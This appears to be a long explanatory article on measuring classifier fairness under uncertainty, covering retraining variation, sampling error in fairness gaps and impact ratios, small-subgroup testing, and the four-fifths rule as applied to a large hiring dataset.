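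The researchers trained a small network with one hidden layer to predict incomes from US census data. They trained it 50 times varying only the initial weights, and 50 times varying only how the training data was shuffled. Every run used the same training and test split. After each epoch they recorded the average of the true positive rate gap and the false positive rate gap between men and women.

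When two runs shared a data order, their gaps rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they shared only the initial weights, the correlation was 0.04. The results were similar for predicting employment (0.89 and 0.01) and for recognising smiles in photographs (0.92 and 0.01). Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, weakened the pattern. At a dropout rate of 30%, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.13. These correlations show that data order drives the changes in the gap, but they don't measure how large the changes are.

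Data order has this effect because the most recent batches influence the network most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 versions of the network with different training histories and trained them all on the same final sequence of batches. As the sequence grew longer, their fairness gaps converged, in far fewer than the 300 epochs of the original training. High-earning women, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their prediction change at some point after accuracy had levelled off. Their true positive rate is also calculated over the fewest people, so each changed prediction moves it more.

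The fairness gap varies about as much between epochs of one run as it does between runs. The cumulative distributions of the gap across 200 separate runs and across the last 200 epochs of a single run never differed by more than 7 percentage points. A developer could therefore estimate retraining variation by testing many epochs of one run, which takes far less compute than training many networks. This works only if the network keeps training for a while after its accuracy has levelled off.

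Developers can also manipulate measured fairness through the order of the training data. Ganesh and colleagues shifted accuracy from one group to another, with little effect on overall accuracy, by moving chosen examples to the end of a single epoch. A similar rearrangement widened the gap between groups even in networks trained with a method meant to improve fairness.

Their network was tiny by current standards, and larger ones may not depend as much on data order. Reruns still mattered in Tomar's 2025 audit, where a new seed and data sample were often enough to produce apparent harm.

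### Fairness methods can increase disagreement

Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found in *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* that a fairness constraint can make retrained models less alike, even though it rules some models out. They trained ten models with different seeds on the same data, applied a fairness method to each, and measured how much each person's score varied across the ten.

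In a task predicting the performance of American high-school students, random forests mostly agreed before the fairness adjustment. Afterwards, about half of the students still had consistent predictions, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin toss. On exam data from Brazil, fairness methods cut the average of the two error rate gaps from 28 points to 4, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But many students' scores varied more between seeds than before. The effect depended on the method, and one method produced models that agreed on 90% of students.

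The paper illustrates this with a population of two groups, where a threshold of 0 makes fewer errors than any other. The average error rate gap between the groups at that threshold is 15 points. If a rule limits the gap to 10 points, the developer has to move the threshold, and two new positions are equally accurate and equally fair. Anyone whose score lies between them is accepted under one and refused under the other.

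In principle, models with equal accuracy across groups can still give every person conflicting predictions. For example, ten models might each misclassify 10% of every group. If no two of them misclassify the same person, every person is misclassified by one model and classified correctly by the other nine.

However, Long and colleagues' main measure may overstate how many decisions change. Some fairness methods output only 0 or 1, and others push scores towards those extremes. If two ordinary models give a student 0.49 and 0.51, the scores barely differ but the decisions do. After a fairness adjustment, the same disagreement might appear as 0 and 1. The variation in scores would then rise sharply, even though the models already made different decisions about the student.

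To reduce this variation, the researchers average the scores of several adjusted models. With 30 models in each average on the Brazilian data and 17 on the American data, scores varied no more than they had before the adjustment. The error rate gaps stayed low, although the theory doesn't guarantee this. The paper proves that two such averages become less likely to differ as the number of models grows, but its bound is loose. Under that bound, it would take nearly 900 models to guarantee that the chance of a 0.1 difference in one person's score is below 5%.

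### Choosing among equally accurate models

Because a model's fairness gap can change with retraining, an auditor can't rely on one model's gap to predict the next model's. But if many models are about equally accurate and some have smaller gaps, a developer can choose one of those while giving up little accuracy. Researchers call a collection of about equally accurate models a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events.

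This choice can have legal consequences in the US. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company may have to justify a system that gives protected groups unequal access to jobs, housing or credit. Even with a justification, it can be liable if a less discriminatory alternative would serve its business equally well.

*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much unfairness such a choice could remove. It treats a model as a list of yes-or-no decisions about N people, which gives 2ᴺ possible models. The most accurate one says yes to everyone whose probability p of a positive outcome is above 0.5. Reversing its decision about one person lowers the expected number of correct decisions by |2p − 1|, which is only 0.04 for someone with a probability of 0.52.

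To equalise selection rates, their algorithm reverses decisions, starting with those it can change with the least loss of accuracy. It rejects people who narrowly passed in the group with the higher selection rate and accepts people who narrowly failed in the other group. It stops when the gap closes or the loss of accuracy reaches the permitted limit.

The lender could close its 9-point gap by accepting 18 more people from group B. If the density of 2.5 continues below the threshold, these people have scores between 0.464 and 0.50. If the scores are also accurate probabilities, each extra acceptance lowers the expected number of correct decisions by an average of 0.036. The total loss is about 0.65 correct decisions out of 1,200, or about 0.05 percentage points of accuracy.

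On real data, Dai and colleagues eliminated the selection rate gap while losing less than half a point of accuracy on German Credit and a health dataset, and slightly more than 2 points on Adult. Random picks from the same sets of models reduced the gap much less. On German Credit, with an allowed accuracy loss of 2 points, the best of 40 random picks would typically have cut the gap by 46%. On the health dataset, random picks from all possible models were not very effective, but picks from logistic regression models did better.

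The paper acknowledges that many of the 2ᴺ models may be impossible to produce by any ordinary training method. This limitation matters most for the models picked at random. The model with the smallest selection rate gap is easier to build, because reversing the decisions closest to the threshold in each group amounts to giving each group its own threshold. A developer who only retrained with new seeds would be unlikely to find that model. Group-specific thresholds also require the system to use group membership to make decisions, and legal scholars disagree about when that is allowed.

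How small the loss is depends on what the developer counts as a loss. Dai and colleagues count all mistakes equally, which few lenders would do. They also use a model to estimate the probabilities, and if those estimates are less reliable for one group, decisions that look close may not actually be close.

Choosing a fairer model also changes whose decisions are likely to be reversed. On German Credit, with a permitted loss of 0.4 points, a random model in the set reverses the decisions of 6.2% of women and 5.1% of men. The model with the smallest selection rate gap reverses the decisions of 11.6% of women and 3.3% of men, because women are the smaller group and each reversal changes their selection rate more. Dai and colleagues describe this as women receiving more arbitrary decisions. But the algorithm only reverses decisions in the direction that narrows the gap, so if women started with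 the lower selection rate, each of their reversals turned a refusal into an acceptance.

If a developer retrains a model several times and picks the version with the smallest gap on a test set, that gap may be small partly because of the people in that set. The gap of Kamp and colleagues' fixed model varied by 4.5 points when only the test sample changed. A smaller gap is an improvement only if it persists on people who were not used to choose the model. The same applies to picking a favourable seed.

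## How much of a measured gap is sampling error?

Every gap the lender measured on its 1,200 test applicants contains some sampling error. The usual measure is the standard error, which is the standard deviation an estimate would have over many samples of the same size.

### The standard error of a gap

If a rate p comes from n independent people, its standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). Groups A and B contain different people, so their errors are independent and the squared standard errors add up:

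standard error of the gap = √( p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B )

Here n is the number of people in the denominator of the rate. For the lender's demographic parity gap, the denominators are 1,000 and 200, which gives

√(0.50 × 0.50 / 1,000 + 0.41 × 0.59 / 200) = 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, in this case from about 1.5 to 16.5 points. The 95% describes the method. If many auditors each drew a fresh sample and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true gap, meaning the gap among all the applicants whom the sample represents.

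| At threshold 0.50 | Measured value | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity gap | 9 points | 3.8 points | 1.5 to 16.5 |
| True positive rate gap | 5 points | 5.2 points | −5 to 15 |
| False positive rate gap | 1.7 points | 4.0 points | −6 to 9 |
| Precision gap | 6.8 points | 5.2 points | −3 to 17 |
| Impact ratio | 0.82 | (see below) | 0.69 to 0.98 |

The difference in selection rates is larger than chance alone would usually produce. The other three gaps could all be zero, but the data don't show that they are. For example, a 15-point gap in true positive rate in favour of group A would fit the data about as well as a 5-point gap in favour of group B.

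These intervals describe uncertainty about a wider population of applicants. The selection rates have no sampling error if the question is only how the lender treated these 1,200 people. Using the wrong kind of uncertainty can hide discrimination, as in work by Huang and Hooker, cited by Rudoler and colleagues, on fixed insurance-pricing algorithms. Unsuitable variance calculations there inflated the uncertainty and obscured discrimination.

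### Larger samples and the threshold

The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size. With 120,000 applicants, 100 times as many as the lender has now, and the same mix of people, the standard error of the true positive rate gap would fall from 5.2 points to 0.52. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 would still widen the gap by 4 points if the score densities stayed the same. Sampling error is the bigger problem at the lender's present sample size, but with 120,000 applicants the choice of threshold would matter more, and testing more people would not reduce its effect.

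A larger sample would, however, show more precisely how sensitive the gap is to the threshold. The 4-point change comes from only nine creditworthy applicants. Its standard error is 2.5 points, so the true change could be anywhere from about −1 to 9 points. (With so few people, even that range is rough.)

The auditor can still estimate the change in the gap more precisely than either gap, because both gaps are measured on the same people and most of the sampling error cancels. Treating the two thresholds as if they had separate samples would give the change a standard error of 7.5 points, three times the correct value.

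### Why the smaller group dominates

Group B contributes 83% of the squared standard error of the demographic parity gap and 88% of the squared standard error of the true positive rate gap. Each group's contribution is inversely proportional to its size, so the smaller group usually contributes more.

Testing more people from group A therefore hardly helps. Even with an unlimited number of them, the standard error of the demographic parity gap would only fall from 3.8 points to 3.5. Adding 200 people from group B instead would cut it to 2.9. An auditor limited to 1,200 cases could also get 2.9 points by testing 600 people from each group.

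The mix of outcomes also affects how many applicants the auditor needs. If the lender's true positive rates stayed at 80% and 75%, an interval narrow enough to exclude zero would require about 4,900 applicants with the present mix, because only one applicant in 15 is a creditworthy member of group B.

### Intervals for a ratio

For the impact ratio, an auditor can calculate the standard error of its logarithm:

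√( (1 − p_A)/(n_A p_A) + (1 − p_B)/(n_B p_B) )

The terms n_A p_A and n_B p_B are the numbers of people selected, 500 and 82, so the standard error is √(0.50/500 + 0.59/82) = 0.091. Subtracting and adding 1.96 times this on the logarithmic scale is equivalent to dividing and multiplying 0.82 by 1.19, which gives an interval from 0.69 to 0.98.

In *Confidence Intervals for Testing Disparate Impact in Fair Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2018) derive an interval for the ratio itself. They use the delta method, which approximates the ratio by a straight line near its true value and applies the central limit theorem. The derivation assumes a classifier fixed in advance, independent test cases and a sample large enough for the errors to roughly follow a bell curve. For the lender, the interval is 0.67 to 0.97, almost the same as the logarithmic interval.

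The two methods' intervals differ more when few people are selected. In the earlier example, with 20 acceptances among 1,000 people and 2 among 200, the ratio is 0.5. The direct interval runs from −0.22 to 1.22, although a ratio of selection rates can't be negative. The logarithmic interval runs from 0.12 to 2.12, which avoids impossible values, but neither interval is reliable with only two acceptances in one group.

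In the German Credit data, Besse and colleagues found an impact ratio of 0.77 by origin, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.87. They conclude that the data do not show discrimination by the four-fifths standard because the ratio is not significantly below 0.8. But it is not significantly above 0.8 either, so the data also do not show that the bank met the standard.

They also compared income models that used protected characteristics such as sex with models that did not. For logistic regression, leaving these characteristics out raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.25 (interval 0.21 to 0.30) to 0.27 (0.23 to 0.31), and they describe such changes as not statistically significant. Overlapping intervals are weak evidence for that conclusion if both models classified the same people. Much of the sampling error would then cancel when the two ratios are compared, as with the lender's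 two thresholds, and a direct test of the change could detect a smaller difference than a check for overlap can.

### Many groups

Sampling error can raise or lower the measured gap between two named groups, so the error averages out over many samples. This doesn't hold when an auditor reports the difference between the highest and lowest rates, as Fairlearn does, because that difference can't be negative.

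Suppose every group has a true selection rate of 50% and an auditor tests 100 people from each. Any gap between the measured rates is then sampling error. Each measured rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is about 5.6 points with two groups, about 15 with ten, and about 25 with 100.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examined six ways of summarising differences across many groups, including the gap and ratio between the highest and lowest rates, the largest departure from the average, and the variance. In simulations of 5,000 people divided equally into 5 to 150 groups, every summary overestimated the true differences, and the overestimate grew as the groups became more numerous and smaller. A developer could therefore conclude that a text classifier's results vary more between 40 languages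 than between 15 age groups when the true variation is the same.

The variance has a simple correction. If σ_k is the standard error of the rate in group k, then on average

measured variance = true variance between groups + average of σ_k²

so the auditor can estimate the last term and subtract it. Suppose ten groups of 100 have rates near 50%, and the measured rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. The measured variance is 36 squared points, and each group's squared standard error is about 25. That leaves 11, so the estimated standard deviation of the true rates is 3.3 points. The subtraction can give a negative number, which Lum and colleagues replace with zero. They trace the estimator to a 1954 paper by the statistician William Cochran, and researchers now use it to combine medical and other studies.

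The correction works badly for the smallest groups. A group of one person has a measured rate of either 0% or 100%, which makes p(1 − p)/n zero, so the auditor subtracts nothing for the group with the least reliable rate. In a group of ten, the formula's estimate is on average 90% of the squared error. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n would correct this underestimate for groups of two or more, but the sampling error of a single person's result can't be estimated from the data. Many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain only one person.

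### Why a naive bootstrap fails

The corrected variance also needs an interval. An obvious way to get one is to bootstrap the people in each group many times, recalculate the statistic each time, and take the middle 95% of the results.

For the lender's signed 9-point gap, this would give nearly the same interval as the formula. It fails for the variance across many groups because resampling adds a second round of sampling error. The original sample already differs from the population, and each bootstrap sample differs from the original sample by about as much again. For a group of n people with true rate μ, the variance of the resampled rate around the truth is

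2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

which is almost twice the usual μ(1 − μ)/n. With 100 people and a true rate of 50%, it is 49.75 squared points instead of 25. Subtracting the usual 25 leaves another 25 behind, so even the corrected estimate is too high in a typical bootstrap sample. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of the whole expression, which they call a double correction.

They tested this on 100 groups containing 5,000 people in total. In half of the scenarios, every group had a true rate of 80%. In the others, the true rates were evenly spaced from 10% to 90%. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, the table gives the share of 95% bootstrap intervals that contained the true variance.

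| Scenario | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true rate, groups of 50 | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same true rate, groups of 10 to 90 | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different true rates, groups of 50 | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different true rates, groups of 10 to 90 | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

An auditor using either of the first two methods would have found differences between groups in every dataset where none existed.

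The choice also affected a result on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model on the Adult data and compared true positive rates across five racial groups and eight age groups. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, but the double-corrected intervals included it. The data were too sparse to establish a difference, especially because the oldest age group made up only 0.1% of the test set, or about 15 people. Developers sometimes drop such groups from the analysis, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalise the people in them.

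### Bounds that hold at any sample size

The bell curve is a poor approximation in small samples. Ethayarajh (2020), in *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, avoids it with Bernstein's inequality, which limits the chance that an average lies far from its true value. In this method, the chance that the measured gap is wrong by more than t is at most

2 × exp( −n t² / (2σ² + 2Ct/(3γ)) )

where n is the total sample size, C is the largest possible cost of one decision (1 for a yes-or-no error) and σ² is the variance of one person's contribution to the gap. The last quantity, γ, is a lower limit on each group's share of the population, which the auditor must know beforehand. People from a rare group carry more weight in the gap, so a small γ makes the bound wider.

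An interval with this guarantee is much wider. For the lender's demographic parity gap, with γ = 1/6 and σ² estimated from the sample, it is 9 ± 14.3 points, compared with 9 ± 7.5 points under the usual formula. If the auditor counts refusals instead of acceptances, the margin grows to 16.6 points, even though the gap is the same size.

Ethayarajh tested the method on a dataset of sentence pairs, treating genres of text as the groups and disagreement among human annotators as the error. Even with samples of 100, the 95% intervals contained the true difference every time. The method was therefore safe, but its intervals were wider than a 95% level requires.

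Ethayarajh also calculated how much data it would take to show gender bias in a program that works out whom a pronoun refers to. If the program were 5 points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on those that don't, the bound would require 11,903 test sentences. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for the purpose, had 3,160, so the test would need 3.8 times as many. Ethayarajh concludes that existing datasets are large enough to identify only the most egregious biases.

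This conclusion depends heavily on the Bernstein bound. The calculation sets σ² to its largest possible value, which here would mean that the program gets every sentence wrong. With the usual formula, about 1,540 sentences are enough even in the worst case, where error rates are near 50%. By that formula, WinoBias is large enough to establish a measured gap of 3.5 points, whereas the Bernstein bound requires 9.75 points. The bound is better suited to an auditor who needs a guarantee from very few cases than to planning a large test.

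### Uncertainty from one cross-validation

Researchers with little data often use cross-validation instead of a single test set. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into ten parts, train a model on nine and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until every part has been the test set. The ten results are not independent, because any two of the models share most of their training data.

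In *Uncertainty Matters*, Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2024) account for the correlation between results from different parts of the data by reducing the effective sample size. They add up each group's ten confusion matrices and divide every count by 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where K is the number of parts and ρ is the correlation. A common assumption is that ρ = 1/K. With ten parts, this means dividing by 1.9, so 80 creditworthy people would count as 42.

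Barrainkua and colleagues estimate the correlation ρ separately for each method and group, because it can differ between them. They then use Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior distribution (here one that favours no cell of the confusion matrix) and updates it with the data. They draw thousands of plausible confusion matrices from the updated distribution, which lets them calculate the uncertainty of any fairness metric, or of accuracy and fairness together.

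One study checked its estimates against 10,000 different ten-fold divisions of the German Credit data. In one comparison, it tested a linear classifier with group-specific thresholds against a method that builds a fairness constraint into training. A method counted as better if it led by more than one percentage point on either accuracy or the true positive rate gap and did not trail by more than that on the other. The method with the fairness constraint was better in 83% of the divisions, and the classifier with group-specific thresholds was better in 2%.

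| Probability that the second method is better | Typical division | Most misleading division |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1/K | 64% | 32% |
| ρ estimated for each method | 78% | 56% |
| Share of all 10,000 divisions | 83% | 83% |

In the most misleading division of the data, conventional cross-validation indicated that the first method was better. When ρ was assumed to be 1/K, the probability that the first method was better was 36%, higher than the probability of the correct answer. Estimating ρ reduced that 36% to 10%.

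All 10,000 divisions used the same 1,000 people. The check therefore shows that the method can predict how much results vary with the division, but it doesn't test whether the method can predict how much they would vary with other borrowers. For a small dataset, the method also requires ten extra cross-validations on half-sized samples to estimate ρ. It estimates the uncertainty for a training procedure, whereas the lender wants to know about the particular model it uses.

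### Small and intersectional groups

Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines characteristics, for example by looking at Black women over 60 instead of at race, sex and age separately. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that changes with group size. It compares each subgroup's selection rate with everyone else's.

If the subgroup and the rest of the sample each contain at least 30 people selected and 30 refused, the auditor uses the ordinary confidence interval for the difference in selection rates and reports a violation when it excludes zero. Otherwise, the auditor uses Bayesian inference with a flat prior, draws many possible pairs of selection rates, and checks whether the middle 95% of their differences excludes zero. The second method doesn't assume a bell curve, but in a very small group the choice of prior affects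 the answer.

The lender accepted 82 people in group B and refused 118, so the ordinary interval can be used for selection rates, and it shows a difference between the groups. The same method can be used for true positive rates, but the lender refused only 20 creditworthy people in group B. The Bayesian interval for the gap in true positive rates is about −4 to 16 points, close to the ordinary one.

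Ferrara and colleagues also calculate the smallest disparity that the test can detect. If the classifier refuses 30% of the whole population, at least six members of a subgroup of ten must be refused before the test detects a disadvantage. At an overall refusal rate of 50%, at least nine must be refused. At 90%, the test cannot detect a disadvantage in a subgroup with fewer than 35 members, even if all of them are refused.

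A significance test was compared with a fixed limit of 10 points on the COMPAS and Adult datasets, using 20 random splits into training and test data. In one small COMPAS subgroup, the gap exceeded 10 points in about half of the splits but was not statistically significant in any. In a large Adult subgroup, the gap stayed within 10 points but was statistically significant.

The steady result for the small subgroup is weak evidence of fairness, because a test that seldom has enough data to detect a violation will find none on most splits, whether or not the classifier treats that subgroup fairly. In very large groups, even tiny gaps become statistically significant. With 500,000 people in each of two groups and selection rates near 50%, a gap of 0.2 points would be significant. The test can show that a gap is unlikely to be pure chance, but someone still has to judge whether the gap is large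 enough to matter.

Testing many subgroups also makes false alarms likely. If 100 subgroups all have equal true rates, separate tests at the 5% level will flag about five of them by chance. An auditor can compensate by using a stricter standard for each subgroup. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* adjusts its counts of violations with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged subgroups.

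### Training a model on significant gaps only

Sampling error affects training as well as auditing. A developer who penalises every gap in the training data will also penalise gaps that arose by chance, which can reduce accuracy without improving fairness for new people. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (November 2026) calls this fairness overfitting and proposes a penalty called SAFER, which concentrates on gaps that are large compared with their sampling error.

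The paper defines the "significant excess" as the distance from zero to the nearer end of a gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. The lender's demographic parity gap has an excess of 1.5 points, and its true positive rate gap has none.

Training improves a model through small adjustments, so any penalty used in training must respond smoothly to them. SAFER therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision with a steep S-shaped curve around the threshold. For each subgroup, it compares the gap with about 1.96 times an estimate of the gap's standard error. It mainly penalises the part above that level, but adds a small penalty for every gap. SAFER derives the estimate from a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well equal and unequal rates explain the data. With the ordinary formula, a tiny group with a measured rate near 0% or 100% would have almost no estimated error,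 so a chance gap would look highly significant. SAFER also holds the estimate constant during each adjustment, because the algorithm could otherwise reduce the penalty by increasing the estimated error without reducing the gap.

The experiments compared methods by log loss, which measures how well predicted probabilities match outcomes (lower is better). For each method, the table gives the lowest log loss among the settings that at least halved the average significant excess in true positive rates.

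| Dataset | SAFER | Similar penalty that ignores sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| US public health coverage | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did best on all five datasets, but the improvement was large only on Adult. The comparison also favours SAFER somewhat, because it measures significant excess, which SAFER was designed to reduce.

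A test on German Credit shows the effect of considering significance more directly. Almost none of the gaps in that dataset were statistically significant. With SAFER, log loss stayed at about 0.53 even under a strong penalty. Without the significance requirement, and with everything else unchanged, log loss rose to about 0.69, the score of a model that gives everyone a probability of 50%. The model lost nearly all its predictive value in removing gaps that might have been due to chance.

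A gap can be real without being statistically significant. A subgroup with few people in the training data needs a larger gap before SAFER gives it much weight, so the groups with the least data get the least protection. Significant excess has the same weakness as a measure of fairness, because testing fewer people widens the intervals and usually lowers the score.

### When the decision rule is itself an estimate

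The lender's intervals treat the model as fixed, which is right for an audit of that model. An institution that updates its models often may want to know how large the gap would be if it applied the threshold to each applicant's true probability of repaying, given the information on the form. Rudoler and colleagues call this "data fairness" because it depends on the population and the choice of inputs, not on any one fitted model.

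The auditor now has to estimate the decision rule as well as the rates. This is why Rudoler and colleagues have to assume that few people lie near the threshold, an assumption known as a margin condition. If D is a person's true probability and c is the threshold, the condition is that in each group

share of people with D within ε of c ≤ C × ε^κ

for every sufficiently small ε, where C and κ are positive constants. A larger κ means that fewer people lie close to the threshold.

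If the model's probabilities are never wrong by more than Δ, only people whose true probability lies within Δ of the threshold can get the wrong decision. By the margin condition, their share is at most C × Δ^κ. The usual interval is valid if that share shrinks faster than the sampling error, which is proportional to 1/√n.

How fast Δ must shrink depends on κ. If the density of true probabilities is positive and smooth at the threshold, as it appears to be from the lender's scores, κ is 1 and Δ must shrink faster than 1/√n. Flexible models usually learn more slowly than that, so the training set would have to be much larger than the test set. If κ is 2, the density falls to zero at the threshold, and Δ only needs to shrink faster than the fourth root of 1/n. If nobody's probability lies within some fixed distance of the threshold, the model only has to become accurate everywhere as the training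 data grow.

In group B, score errors of 0.01 could flip enough decisions to change the selection rate by 2.5 percentage points. With 200 people, the sampling error of that rate is 3.5 points, so the flips could already add substantially to the error. With 20,000 people and the same model, the sampling error would be only 0.35 points, and the possible error from flips would be about seven times as large.

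Testing more people can make an interval more misleading if the training set stays the same size. Rudoler and colleagues showed this in simulations that compared average predicted probabilities without applying a threshold. The population had no gap, but models trained on small samples often learned a false one. As the test sample grew, the ordinary intervals narrowed around each model's own gap and contained the population's gap of zero less often.

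For average probabilities, a correction based on the model's prediction errors can reduce this problem. On the Adult data, it changed the estimated gap between male and female high earners from 10.1 points (interval 7.4 to 12.9) to 7.2 (3.9 to 10.5). The method has no such correction for yes-or-no decisions. The margin condition is supposed to make flips negligible, so the estimate and interval are the same as those for the fixed model. On Adult, both give a demographic parity gap of 17.6 points (16.6 to 18.6). These results don't show whether the condition holds.

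### What the interval leaves out

The lender's interval of 1.5 to 16.5 points applies to one model at one threshold. It does not account for how much retraining could move the gap. At a threshold of 0.51, the interval for the demographic parity gap is about 3 to 18 points. If the lender picked the threshold with the smallest gap on these 1,200 applicants, the interval for that gap would be too optimistic, as it would be if the lender picked the best of several retrained models.

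Wrong labels can be a worse problem than sampling error, because a larger sample narrows the interval without correcting the labels. Suppose that errors in credit files led the auditor to record ten creditworthy applicants from group B as not creditworthy, and that the lender had refused all ten. The group's correct true positive rate would be 60 out of 90, or 66.7%, and the gap would be 13.3 points instead of the measured 5. With 1,200 applicants, the interval of −5 to 15 points still includes 13.3. With 120,000 applicants and the same rate of recording errors, the interval would be 4 to 6 points, which excludes it.

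## What happens when a pass mark is applied to an unstable metric?

A pass mark is a threshold on the metric. It turns a number such as an impact ratio into a pass or fail for the classifier, just as the decision threshold turns an applicant's score into a loan or a refusal. If the metric is close to the pass mark, a small change in the metric can reverse the result.

The lender's impact ratio of 0.82 is close to the best-known pass mark, 0.80. Group A's selection rate is 50%, so group B needs a rate of at least 40%, or 80 of its 200 applicants, to pass. The lender accepted 82. Three fewer acceptances in group B would have lowered the ratio to 0.79, a fail. Thirteen more acceptances in group A, with no change in group B, would also have pushed the ratio below 0.80. If the score densities just above 0.50 are even, the ratio drops below 0.80 once the decision threshold passes about 0.506.

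### The four-fifths rule

The 0.80 mark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. One was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ban on job discrimination in Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring or promotion procedure substantially disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group.

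The Guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.80 limit. A difference too small to breach it can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger difference may not count if the numbers are small and it is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may consider results over a longer period or from the same procedure used in the same way elsewhere.

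In a 1979 set of questions and answers, the agencies gave the example of an employer that hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the ratio is 0.75. The agencies would not assume adverse impact from these figures alone. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black selection rate would have been 20% and the white rate 18.75%. The figures are also weak evidence because the usual 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.3.

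The lender's result is more robust, because one flip can't give group B the higher rate. The difference in selection rates is statistically significant at thresholds of 0.50 and 0.51, although the ratio passes at 0.50 and fails at 0.51. A regulator who considered significance as well as the ratio would therefore have similar evidence at both thresholds.

But a significance test has a pass mark too. A common test divides the gap by its standard error, calculated as if both groups had the same rate, and the gap counts as significant if the result is at least 1.96. The lender's result is 2.3. Three more acceptances in group B would lower it to 1.94, so the gap would no longer be significant.

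### False alarms between equally treated groups

Suppose two groups have the same true selection rate p, and an auditor tests n people from each. The earlier formula for the standard error of the impact ratio's logarithm then simplifies to

√( 2(1 − p) / (np) )

One group falls below four-fifths of the other when this logarithm is more than 0.223 away from zero, because ln 0.8 = −0.223. The chance of a false alarm is therefore about

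2 × Φ(−0.223 / standard error)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

| People per group | True selection rate | Expected number selected per group | Chance of a ratio below 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 25 | 26% |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 24% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 100 | 11% |
| 500 | 50% | 250 | 0.04% |

The false alarm rate depends far more on the expected number selected, np, than on the number of applicants. An employer that selects 10% of 500 people per group has almost as high a false alarm rate as one that selects 50% of 50. To keep the rate to 5%, an auditor needs about 77 selections per group when the selection rate is 50%, or about 139 when it is 10%.

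False alarms become more common as the number of groups grows, because the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate. With six groups of 50 people, each with a true rate of 50%, at least one group would fall below the mark in nearly 90% of samples.

The ratio can also miss a real disparity. If the true rates are 50% and 35%, the true ratio is 0.70, but with 50 people per group the measured ratio would be 0.80 or higher in about 29% of samples. Requiring statistical significance as well would limit false alarms between two equally treated groups to about 5%, but it would cut the chance of detecting this disparity from 71% to about a third.

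Larger samples make the result more consistent unless the true ratio is very close to the pass mark. If the lender's true ratio is 0.82, about 39% of fresh samples of 1,200 applicants would give a ratio below 0.80. With 120,000 applicants, only about 0.3% would. But if the true ratio is exactly 0.80, about half of all samples will fail, however large they are.

### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applies both the ratio and a significance test to real hiring data. The researchers studied pymetrics, a company whose models score job applicants on how they play online games. The data cover 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The researchers counted an applicant as recommended if the score was above 0.5.

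Every racial group passed when all the applications were pooled, but the results were different when each position was analyzed separately. In the pooled data, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reached the same conclusion with pooled data.

| Group | Impact ratio, all applications pooled | Positions with adverse impact, before correction | After correction |
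|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.90 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 0.91 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.97 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 1.00 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Pooling hides these cases because a position where a group does well offsets one where it does badly. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a system that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could have equal selection rates overall. They argue that the Guidelines call for a separate analysis of each job. When numbers are small, the Guidelines allow evidence from elsewhere, but only for the same procedure used in the same way. However, pymetrics generally trained a different model for each client's role.

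Separate analyses have smaller samples, so the researchers took three precautions. They left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false positives.

The minimum of 30 applicants gives little protection by itself, because it counts applicants of all races together. A position could qualify with 25 white applicants and five Black ones. If the model recommended 15 of the white applicants, the significance test would find adverse impact only if the model recommended none of the Black applicants. The test can therefore miss adverse impact in small positions that meet the minimum.

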